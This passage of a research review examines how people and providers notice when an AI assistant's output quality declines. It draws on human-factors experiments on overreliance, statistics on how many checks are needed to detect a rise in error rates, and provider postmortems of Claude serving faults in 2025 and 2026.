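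Unlike approval rates, this result measures how often testers catch dangerous commands. It combines *v* and *s*, because a tester who approved a dangerous command might not have read it, or might have read it without recognising the danger. The share refused also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, so testers late in a session may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

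Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than tracking how each person's attention changed. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic published the result to support a product change that replaces these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the rates are so low that real users could be several times as careful and still miss many dangerous commands.

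If the error rate doubled while the share of errors caught in the contract office fell in the same way, from 17% to 5%, the staff would report 2 errors a week instead of 3.4.

People who do check can miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic tests did not catch. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants did more than run the supplied tests in 65 of 71 usable cases (91.5%), but they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%).

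One task involved a program that was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example provided might not expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. Asking the agent hardly counts towards *v*, since that check may not compare the code with anything independent of the agent. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

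Participants then saw their results and did a second set of tasks. They made extra checks about as often as before, yet the share of defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They seem to have improved by choosing checks better and interpreting the checks' results better, though practice may have contributed. The number of checks is therefore an incomplete measure, since *v* hardly changed while *s* nearly doubled.

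Checking can also rise when an assistant becomes unreliable. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos using an AI assistant that was helpful at first and later deceptive. The share of cases in which they asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. These figures measure checking directly, unlike an approval rate. But they cover only a few rounds, over which more participants also went straight to the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video.

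### Why people say they look less

The appearance of an output may affect how often users check it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. In the 12.3% where Claude produced an artefact, such as a document or a program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations. They were also 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, although they gave more detailed instructions at the start.

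Anthropic's analysis compares kinds of conversation and does not track users over time, so it can't show that anyone's checking declined. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished and therefore not worth questioning, that some of these tasks may depend less on factual accuracy, or that users may check the work elsewhere. The analysis detects only what people write in the conversation, so it would count an employee who checked every clause of a contract without mentioning it as having checked nothing.

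Surveys add little evidence about how often people check AI output. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share of respondents using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while confidence in their ability to prove an answer correct fell for harder problems. But the three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, with some changes in membership between rounds, and the questions covered people's confidence in verifying answers, not how often they did so.

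Interviews are more informative about why people check less. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. People said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and when the AI had already done well. One recalled checking its work at first and then deciding to stop: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

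The interviews also suggest that people may check less out of habit or because they have good reason to trust the AI more, and that sometimes both are true of the same person. Several people said they had deliberately chosen not to spend time on unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been paying attention. One of them noticed this on finding that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said it was a reminder to make more effort.

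In the later experiment, that kind of reminder seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

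## Whether users notice when a trusted assistant gets worse

Rising approval rates can't show whether users would notice a decline, because nobody measured the quality of the work the users approved. Researchers can test this in an experiment by making an assistant worse at a known moment and recording how long people keep following it.

### A chess adviser that suddenly failed

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, gave 30 chess puzzles to each of 100 people who knew the rules. In each puzzle, the participant chose a move, saw an AI assistant's suggestion, and then made a final move. For half the participants, the assistant suggested the best move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles, but only 20% of the time in the last ten. Its other suggestions were all bad moves. For the other half, the assistant improved from 20% to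 80%.

In a reanalysis of the data, Liu (2026, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*) found that 69.6% of participants' final moves were good in the ten puzzles before the assistant got worse. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five puzzles and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing the assistant's suggestions showed no such change, so harder puzzles or tiredness can't explain the fall.

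After the change, someone who copied every suggestion would have made good moves about 20% of the time, almost exactly the rate participants achieved at first. Among the 48 people who had been doing well enough for a meaningful comparison, only four got back to 90% of their earlier level by the last five puzzles. The partial recovery may overstate what people learned, because only two of the ten puzzles came with good suggestions. If both tended to come late, results would have improved without anyone becoming more sceptical.

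Immediately after each final move, participants saw a message showing whether the move was advantageous (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making*). A good move earned five points, a bad one lost five, and a total above 40 earned a cash prize.

Participants received no feedback on their first choice. Someone who gave up a good move for a bad suggestion learned only that the final move was bad, not that their own would have been better. This may help explain the original study's main finding, that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they took its advice. Chong and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for the assistant's failures and then relied on it even more.

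### From a sudden collapse to a slow decline

The chess players had far more evidence of a decline than the staff of the contract office would have. Their assistant's error rate rose from 20% to 80%, while the office's rises from 2% to 4%. A standard way to compare the two is to calculate how strongly one result, on average, favours "the assistant has got worse" over "nothing has changed":

*p*₁ × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))

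Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ is the new one. The result is 0.83 for the chess assistant and 0.0079 for the contract assistant. One puzzle in which a participant followed the suggestion therefore provided as much evidence as about 105 summaries checked without missing any errors. An employee who checks five summaries a week would need about 21 weeks to gather that much evidence.

If people keep following a failing adviser despite such strong evidence, they seem unlikely to notice a rise from 2% to 4% from their own experience. The experiment didn't test that, though. A slow decline gives people more time to adjust, and the chess players might have stopped following the bad advice if they had been given more than ten puzzles. But a slow decline has no clear "before" and "after", which probably makes it harder to recognise. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

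An experiment that lowered reliability slowly could settle whether users notice, but Liu's collection of datasets doesn't include one. Liu searched through August 2026 for public datasets that recorded people's decisions around AI advice and included the correct answers. Of the five studies Liu selected, only the chess experiment had a lasting change in reliability. Slow-decline experiments may exist among studies whose data isn't public.

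### Wrong advice mixed with good advice

An assistant that has drifted is still right most of the time. Two of the other studies that Liu reanalysed are closer to this situation. In one, 244 people without special expertise made judgments about art. In the other, 223 practitioners with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged cases in that field. Everyone answered 24 questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong five times.

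On those five questions, accuracy fell from 51.2% before the advice to 34.0% after it in the art study, and from 51.0% to 43.9% in the dermatology study. The studies' tasks and participants differed too much to attribute the smaller fall to expertise.

The dermatology practitioners seldom changed their minds, which helped them only when the AI was wrong. They kept a correct first answer 85% of the time when the AI's was wrong, compared with 67% in the art study, but corrected a wrong first answer only 10% of the time when the AI's was right, compared with 31%. Within the art study, participants who did better on the five questions with bad advice tended to do worse on the 19 with good advice.

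Rejecting all advice would therefore not solve the problem. Someone who is right half the time without advice would score 50% by ignoring this adviser and 79% by always following it. In the contract office, ignoring the assistant would mean reading every contract and discarding 960 good summaries to avoid 40 bad ones. Users would have to reject only the bad outputs, which they can do only if something distinguishes them from the good ones.

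Misleading advice does not always do much harm. In a trip-planning study with 258 participants, accuracy on the questions with wrong advice was 47.3% before people saw the advice and 45.7% afterwards. Teaching people to judge their own ability may not protect them from wrong advice. In a study of logical reasoning with 249 participants, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their performance to assess it more accurately, but Liu found no measurable change in how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

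### An assistant that is wrong from the start

The chess players learned how each move turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people get no such feedback.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI chatbot, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

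The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second were not. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not, and half of the 420 saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. It was also a harder test for the chatbot, because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who had conversations switched to the chatbot's answer in the last one.

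| Experiment | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, without feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied less on a chatbot that had given them wrong answers, although in the first experiment most still followed it after four in a row. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

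People in the second experiment had some sense that the chatbot was unreliable. On a seven-point scale of how often it said incorrect things, they gave the always-wrong chatbot 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, but they followed both equally. Even in the first experiment, where feedback made the errors obvious, people couldn't tell why they had occurred and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

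Trust also started high. In a fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones, people switched to the AI's answer in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, even though it had no track record yet. The figure for human advisers was 50%. In the researchers' planned comparison, a good record did not significantly increase this initial trust, but trust fell when feedback exposed errors. If real users behave similarly, they can stop questioning an assistant without first seeing months of good work.

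These experiments don't show how people respond to a decline, since the chatbot's accuracy didn't fall during the first four conversations. The conversations were short, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, which an ordinary assistant's provider presumably wouldn't do. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that in some earlier studies of human advisers, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Advisers in one of those studies estimated the dates of historical events, so a wild guess or a very wide range could reveal ignorance, but a fluent summary of a contract contains few such clues.

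Prior knowledge helped people tell false claims from true ones. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident in their answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim than a true one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. An employee who negotiated a contract may therefore catch a wrong notice period in the summary, while a colleague who has never seen it probably won't.

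Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, but the office can check its contracts. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much like the office's. They asked people to judge each detail that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some people had the full article, some had the three most relevant passages, and some had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

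People with the AI explanations accepted more of the answers and were less likely to detect errors. People with the passages judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, and faster, though the full article may be better for complex answers. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so more neutral explanations might do less harm. But an employee who asks the assistant to defend its own summary may get a similarly one-sided explanation.

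### Losing the skill to check

A user who suspects a decline still has to recognise errors, and people may lose that ability when an assistant does the work for them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

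The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones was stable. In week four, 27% of participants expressed more confidence in the AI than they had at the start, and some of them said it had taught them to identify true information.

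The 15.3-point fall is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. It compares judgments people made just after using the chatbot in the first session and in the last, although *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons's account of the study for MIT, describes it as a fall from before the study started. If the loss of skill were lasting, people should also have done worse at the start of later sessions, before using the chatbot again. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a lasting loss.

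Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain part of the fall. They had no comparison group that did the same task without AI, so they can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom with the task. Participants also judged only a few items per session from a pool of 49, so differences in difficulty between items could also have affected the results.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI before and after the centres began using it to find growths in the bowel in late 2021. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors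 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%).

The fall in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. According to HMP Global Learning Network, its 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link with AI exposure remained in an analysis that included patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and compared two periods, with no similar centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway. After introducing AI, the centres randomly chose which examinations would use it, but that doesn't make patients or working conditions comparable with those of the earlier period. A heavier workload, for example, could also have lowered detection.

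The study covered only the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. That seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. If so, they could recover as soon as they knew they had to rely on themselves, whereas rebuilding a lost skill would take practice.

Either cause would lower the share of errors that staff catch. Even if the contract office went back to checking every summary once somebody suspected a decline, staff would therefore underestimate how much the error rate had risen.

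## How fewer checks delay the discovery of a decline

An office that cuts back on checking usually still checks some summaries, and the errors it finds in them are its main evidence about quality. With fewer checks, the office can still discover a decline, but it takes much longer, and until then the number of errors found can be misleading.

### Why the number of errors found can stay flat

If staff choose what to check without regard to which summaries are bad, the number of errors they catch each week depends on the number of summaries (*N*), the error rate (*e*), the share checked (*v*) and the catch rate (*s*). On average it is:

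*N* × *e* × *v* × *s*

Suppose staff check 40% of the 1,000 summaries each week and catch every error in the ones they check. At an error rate of 2%, they catch 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 8 errors a week. If the error rate doubles to 4% while the share they check halves to 20%, they still log 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 8 errors a week, but the number they miss rises from 12 to 32.

Eight errors a week would also fit an error rate of 16% with 5% of summaries checked. The office therefore can't judge quality from a flat count of errors or complaints unless somebody also records how many outputs people checked. With that record, it can calculate that 8 errors is 2% of 400 checks but 4% of 200. Even this figure is too low if the checks miss errors, because it estimates *s* × *e*, not *e*.

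### How many checks a decline takes to show

Chance can also produce a bad run of checks, so the office needs enough of them to tell a real rise from bad luck. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for detecting a rise from a known rate *p*₀ to a higher rate *p*₁:

*n* = ((*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

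The value of *z*₁ sets how often the office raises a false alarm, and *z*₂ sets how likely it is to notice a real rise. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then requires ((1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.02)², or about 390 checks. Among 390 summaries, staff would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. They would raise the alarm at 13 or more. An optional correction for the formula's approximations adds 50 checks.

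The table shows how long 390 checks take and how many extra errors the assistant makes in that time because its error rate has doubled. The last column gives the delay when checks catch only half the errors.

| Share checked | Checks a week | Weeks needed, all errors caught | Extra errors in that time | Weeks needed, half of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 156 | 16 |
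| 1% | 10 | 39 | 780 | 79 |

A bigger office would not avoid these extra errors. If it had ten times as many summaries and checked the same share, staff would finish 390 checks ten times sooner, but the assistant would also make errors ten times as fast.

These delays are optimistic because the office has a one in five chance of missing the rise in its first 390 checks. The formula also assumes that the whole rise happens at once and that staff know the old rate, which they do only because they once checked everything. Smaller rises take far longer to detect. Detecting an update that raises the error rate from 2% to 2.5% takes about 5,200 checks, which would take more than five weeks if staff checked every summary and two years if they checked 5% of them. If such updates arrive every three months, an office that checks 5% of its summaries will make only 650 checks between updates.

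False alarms also accumulate when an office repeats the test. At 400 checks a week, the office would get a false alarm about every 20 weeks even if the assistant's quality never changed, which is one reason to use a method designed for continuous monitoring, such as CUSUM.

### When a check misses the error

If staff catch half the errors, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% looks to them like a rise from 1% to 2%. Detecting that takes about 790 checks, roughly twice as many as they would need if they caught every error.

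A catch rate that low is plausible even when people look at the right information. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated fault-diagnosis aid. In the first experiment, 18 participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and 11 of them had opened all the data they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second experiment, 11 participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the data, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what it had shown. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

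The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each, about a moral judgment on a picture and a short scenario, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no error, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Comparing a summary with a contract is a different task from judging a moral argument, but a decline that consists mostly of omitted clauses would probably take longer to notice than one that consists of wrong dates.

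The delay grows much more if the catch rate falls while the error rate rises. If the catch rate drops from 80% to 55%, as in the luggage example, the observed error rate rises only from 1.6% to 2.2%, and staff need about 3,000 checks to detect the change. If the catch rate halves while the error rate doubles, the observed rate doesn't change at all, and staff can't detect the decline from it however many checks they do.

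### What a run of clean checks proves

People who check only occasionally will often find nothing wrong for a long time. If the error rate is *e* and checks catch every error, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* checks with no errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

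Fifty checks that find no errors are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 6%, three times the rate the office started with. An employee who checks one summary a week would need about a year to make that many. The chance of finding no errors in that year is 36% if the error rate is still 2%, and 13% if it has doubled to 4%, so finding none is only weak evidence that the assistant hasn't got worse.

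Researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For the office, that means dividing the limit by the share of errors that staff catch. If they catch half, 50 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule to the decision to stop reviewing AI drafts. Showing that the error rate is below an acceptable level *q* takes about 3/*q* checks that find no errors, all on the same kind of work. In Lijo's experiment, an AI model wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. But such a result describes the assistant at the time of the checks, and would be out of date if an unannounced update came the following week.

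### How checking can keep falling

People who make fewer checks notice fewer of the errors that would make them more careful, which can lead them to check even less. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes this as a self-amplifying loop, with an opposing loop that starts when people notice a failure.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, puts part of this into equations. In them, perceived reliability is a weighted average of what people were told about an assistant and the share of its answers they have seen to be right, and people check less as it rises. In Trattner's setting, people learn after every answer whether the assistant was right, but the contract office never learns this about a summary nobody checked, and staff may assume it was fine.

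A simple model shows what that assumption can do. Each month, the error rate that staff believe in moves halfway towards the share of all summaries in which they caught an error:

new perceived rate = ½ × (old perceived rate + *v* × *s* × *e*)

Suppose also that the share they check is 20 times the perceived rate, so they check 40% when they believe that 2% of summaries are wrong. The values ½ and 20 are only illustrative. The table follows the office for five months and assumes that staff catch every error in the summaries they check.

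| Month | True error rate | Perceived error rate | Share checked | Errors caught a week | Errors missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 40% | 8.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 28% | 5.6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.0% | 20% | 7.8 | 32 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9% | 18% | 7.1 | 33 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.8% | 16% | 6.4 | 34 |

When the true error rate doubles in month 3, staff catch more errors than in month 2 but fewer than in month 1. Catching these extra errors slows the fall in checking but doesn't stop it. With these values, checking recovers only if the true error rate passes 5%, or 10% if staff catch half the errors.

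The loop depends on staff counting unchecked summaries as correct. If they divided the errors they caught by the number of summaries they checked, they would see the error rate rise from 2% to 4% and would check more. Keeping a record of checks would help break the loop and make the error log possible to interpret.

In a study by Park and colleagues, average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.2 for error-free explanations and 2.9 for those with an omission, the error people most often missed. For errors they caught more often, it was 2.2 to 2.3. This suggests that errors people don't notice reduce their trust much less than errors they do.

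In Lijo's experiment, a reviewer checked less when told that errors were rare, although the reviewer was an AI model. Each brief it reviewed contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong one. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Its instructions stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error, so it may have calculated how much to check, which people in an office wouldn't do.

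When Lijo varied the error rate and stated it truthfully, 96% of reviews involved looking up either nothing or everything. If people behave the same way, checking could stop abruptly instead of shrinking month by month. The theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also predicts an abrupt stop.

The best direct test of the loop in people only partly supports it. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 students work with the life-support aid, which gave some of them 20 correct diagnoses in a row before it failed. Trust rose as the aid kept being right, but the share of necessary data that students opened did not fall significantly. It averaged 92.0% for students who had seen no failure and 97.4% for those who had seen one at the start.

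The opposing loop was stronger. After one early failure, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while checking stayed near its maximum. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 20.4% of participants who had not experienced an earlier failure followed its wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. However, the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check every diagnosis, and the longest sessions lasted only about two hours. Months of office work without such an instruction would give the loop more time to develop.

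People may also check chatbots as a routine, regardless of how reliable they think the chatbots are. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises this possibility and notes that earlier work hasn't directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday use. General awareness of AI errors might help too. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found high awareness of such mistakes, and many respondents said they checked for them. A fixed routine of 50 checks a week would prevent the spiral in the table, though the office would still need about eight weeks to notice the decline.

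### Checking what looks suspicious

All these calculations assume that staff choose summaries to check without regard to which are bad. However, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users rarely check systematically, and that their decision to check seems to depend on how relevant an answer is and on the possible consequences of an error. People also have reason to check an answer that looks odd.

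Suppose 50 of the week's 1,000 summaries look odd, and these include 10 of the 20 bad ones. Staff who check only the odd ones will catch 10 errors in 50 checks. This is a sensible way to find errors, since 50 random checks would catch about one, but it gives a poor estimate of quality. Dividing 10 by 50 gives an error rate of 20%, ten times the true rate, and dividing 10 by 1,000 gives 1%, half the true rate.

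The estimate can also stay the same when quality falls. If the assistant starts making 20 more errors a week, all in summaries that look normal, staff will still find 10. Waiting longer won't reveal the decline, because they never check the summaries that got worse. If an update also makes the writing smoother, so that only five of the 40 bad summaries look odd, staff will find five errors instead of 10, even though the total has doubled.

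The errors users report are also a selective sample because some users are much more likely to object than others. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 63% of the conversations, but in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would catch only the 12% that were clearly visible.

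That figure probably overstates how often users fail to notice. Most of the conversations had only one message from the user, who may have seen the failure and left. In longer conversations, 50% of failures came without any sign. Newer models failed much less often when Potts and Sudhof gave them 2,000 of the same prompts, but the labelling models still classed most of their failures as invisible.

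*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that when users showed the most skill with AI, 59% of failures were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% when they showed the least. If an update caused 100 more failures in each group, the most skilled users would therefore produce about five times as many visible complaints as the least skilled.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to state how common a side effect is.

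### Whether a provider would notice first

A single office may need months to notice a decline, but the assistant's provider receives reports from all its customers. With millions of users, the provider might get enough reports to spot a problem within days, even if users check only a tiny share of outputs.

This argument is sound for a common fault. Suppose a provider's customers receive 100 million summaries a week, check 1% of them, catch half the errors in those, and report 1% of the errors they catch. At an error rate of 2%, the provider receives 100 reports a week, varying by about 10 from week to week if the reports are independent. If the error rate doubles for everyone, reports rise to 200, an increase far too large to be due to chance. An office that checked 1% of its own summaries and caught half the errors in them would need 79 weeks to find the same decline.

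A provider that pools error reports from its customers still can't tell a change in quality from a change in checking. If it receives 100 reports a week, and customers then halve their checking while the error rate doubles, it will keep receiving 100. Pooling reduces random variation, but it doesn't show how many outputs people checked. Pooling works best for sudden faults, because checking has little time to change before the reports come in.

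Pooling helps much less with a fault that affects few users. Suppose the error rate doubles only for ten offices whose contracts use an unusual kind of annex. They receive 10,000 summaries a week, so the fault adds 200 errors a week and, at the same reporting rate, about one extra report every two years. Even if all their summaries were wrong, the provider would get only about one extra report every two weeks, too few to stand out among the usual 100. It might notice the fault if it thought to sort reports by type of annex. If the fault comes from an office's own software or a change in its contracts, other customers may have nothing to report.

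Pooling can't reveal a fault that every user misses. If summaries leave out a clause and nobody checks for missing clauses, even 100 million summaries will produce no reports of the omission. Even if users caught one such omission in every thousand they checked, the provider would receive about one report every five weeks if 2% of all summaries had an omission.

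## How deployed assistants have got worse and what revealed it

In the best-documented cases, providers took weeks to spot common faults, though reports from millions of users should make this possible within days. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of investigations that began with complaints from users. These accounts are the best evidence of how deployed assistants get worse, because a provider can see which software and servers handled each request. But the companies are describing their own mistakes, and outsiders can check few of the details.

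### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the system that serves its Claude models. Users began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

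The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own platforms and Google's cloud service by 16 September.

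Among customers who bought Sonnet 4 through other companies, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each message independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of at least one misrouted message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted this way. Their risks weren't independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. As a result, some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

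A hypothetical example shows why the early complaints didn't stand out. Suppose that 2% of correctly routed requests and 20% of misrouted ones produce an error, and that complaints rise in proportion to errors. A provider that normally gets 100 complaints a week would get 107 if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, which is within the usual variation of about 10. If 16% were misrouted all week, it would get 244. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change, because such changes were routine.

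Two more faults appeared while the routing error was still active. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted three days for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and eight days for Sonnet 4.

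The other fault made the model miss good tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The failure came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and later found complaints about Opus 3 that matched it, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

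### Why tests missed the faults and privacy rules slowed the diagnosis

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations on changes, had engineers try them, and deployed them to a small group first. It concedes that its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still end in a correct answer.

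The evaluations were also noisy. On the assumptions in the example above, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers raises the overall error rate only from 2% to 2.14%, and detecting that would take about 60,000 test questions. Even a test that large would miss a routing error unless its questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic promised to start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which suggests it hadn't been doing so.

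Privacy rules then slowed the search for causes. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback. The controls protect confidential material such as contracts, but they also kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. User feedback therefore both alerted engineers to the problem and gave them examples to study. If users had stopped looking closely at Claude's answers, the engineers would have had little warning and few examples.

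Anthropic explained the problems to customers in stages. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice from 29 August, in which Anthropic attributed lower quality in Opus 4.1 to a software rollout that it had since reversed. Sonnet 4 was still producing stray characters, and the worst misrouting came two days later, but an office that read the notice could reasonably have concluded that the trouble was over. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced two faults on 9 September, added on 12 September that one of them also affected Opus 3, and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

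### Three faults in Claude Code in March and April 2026

Problems in the harness, the software around the model, caused the next wave of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

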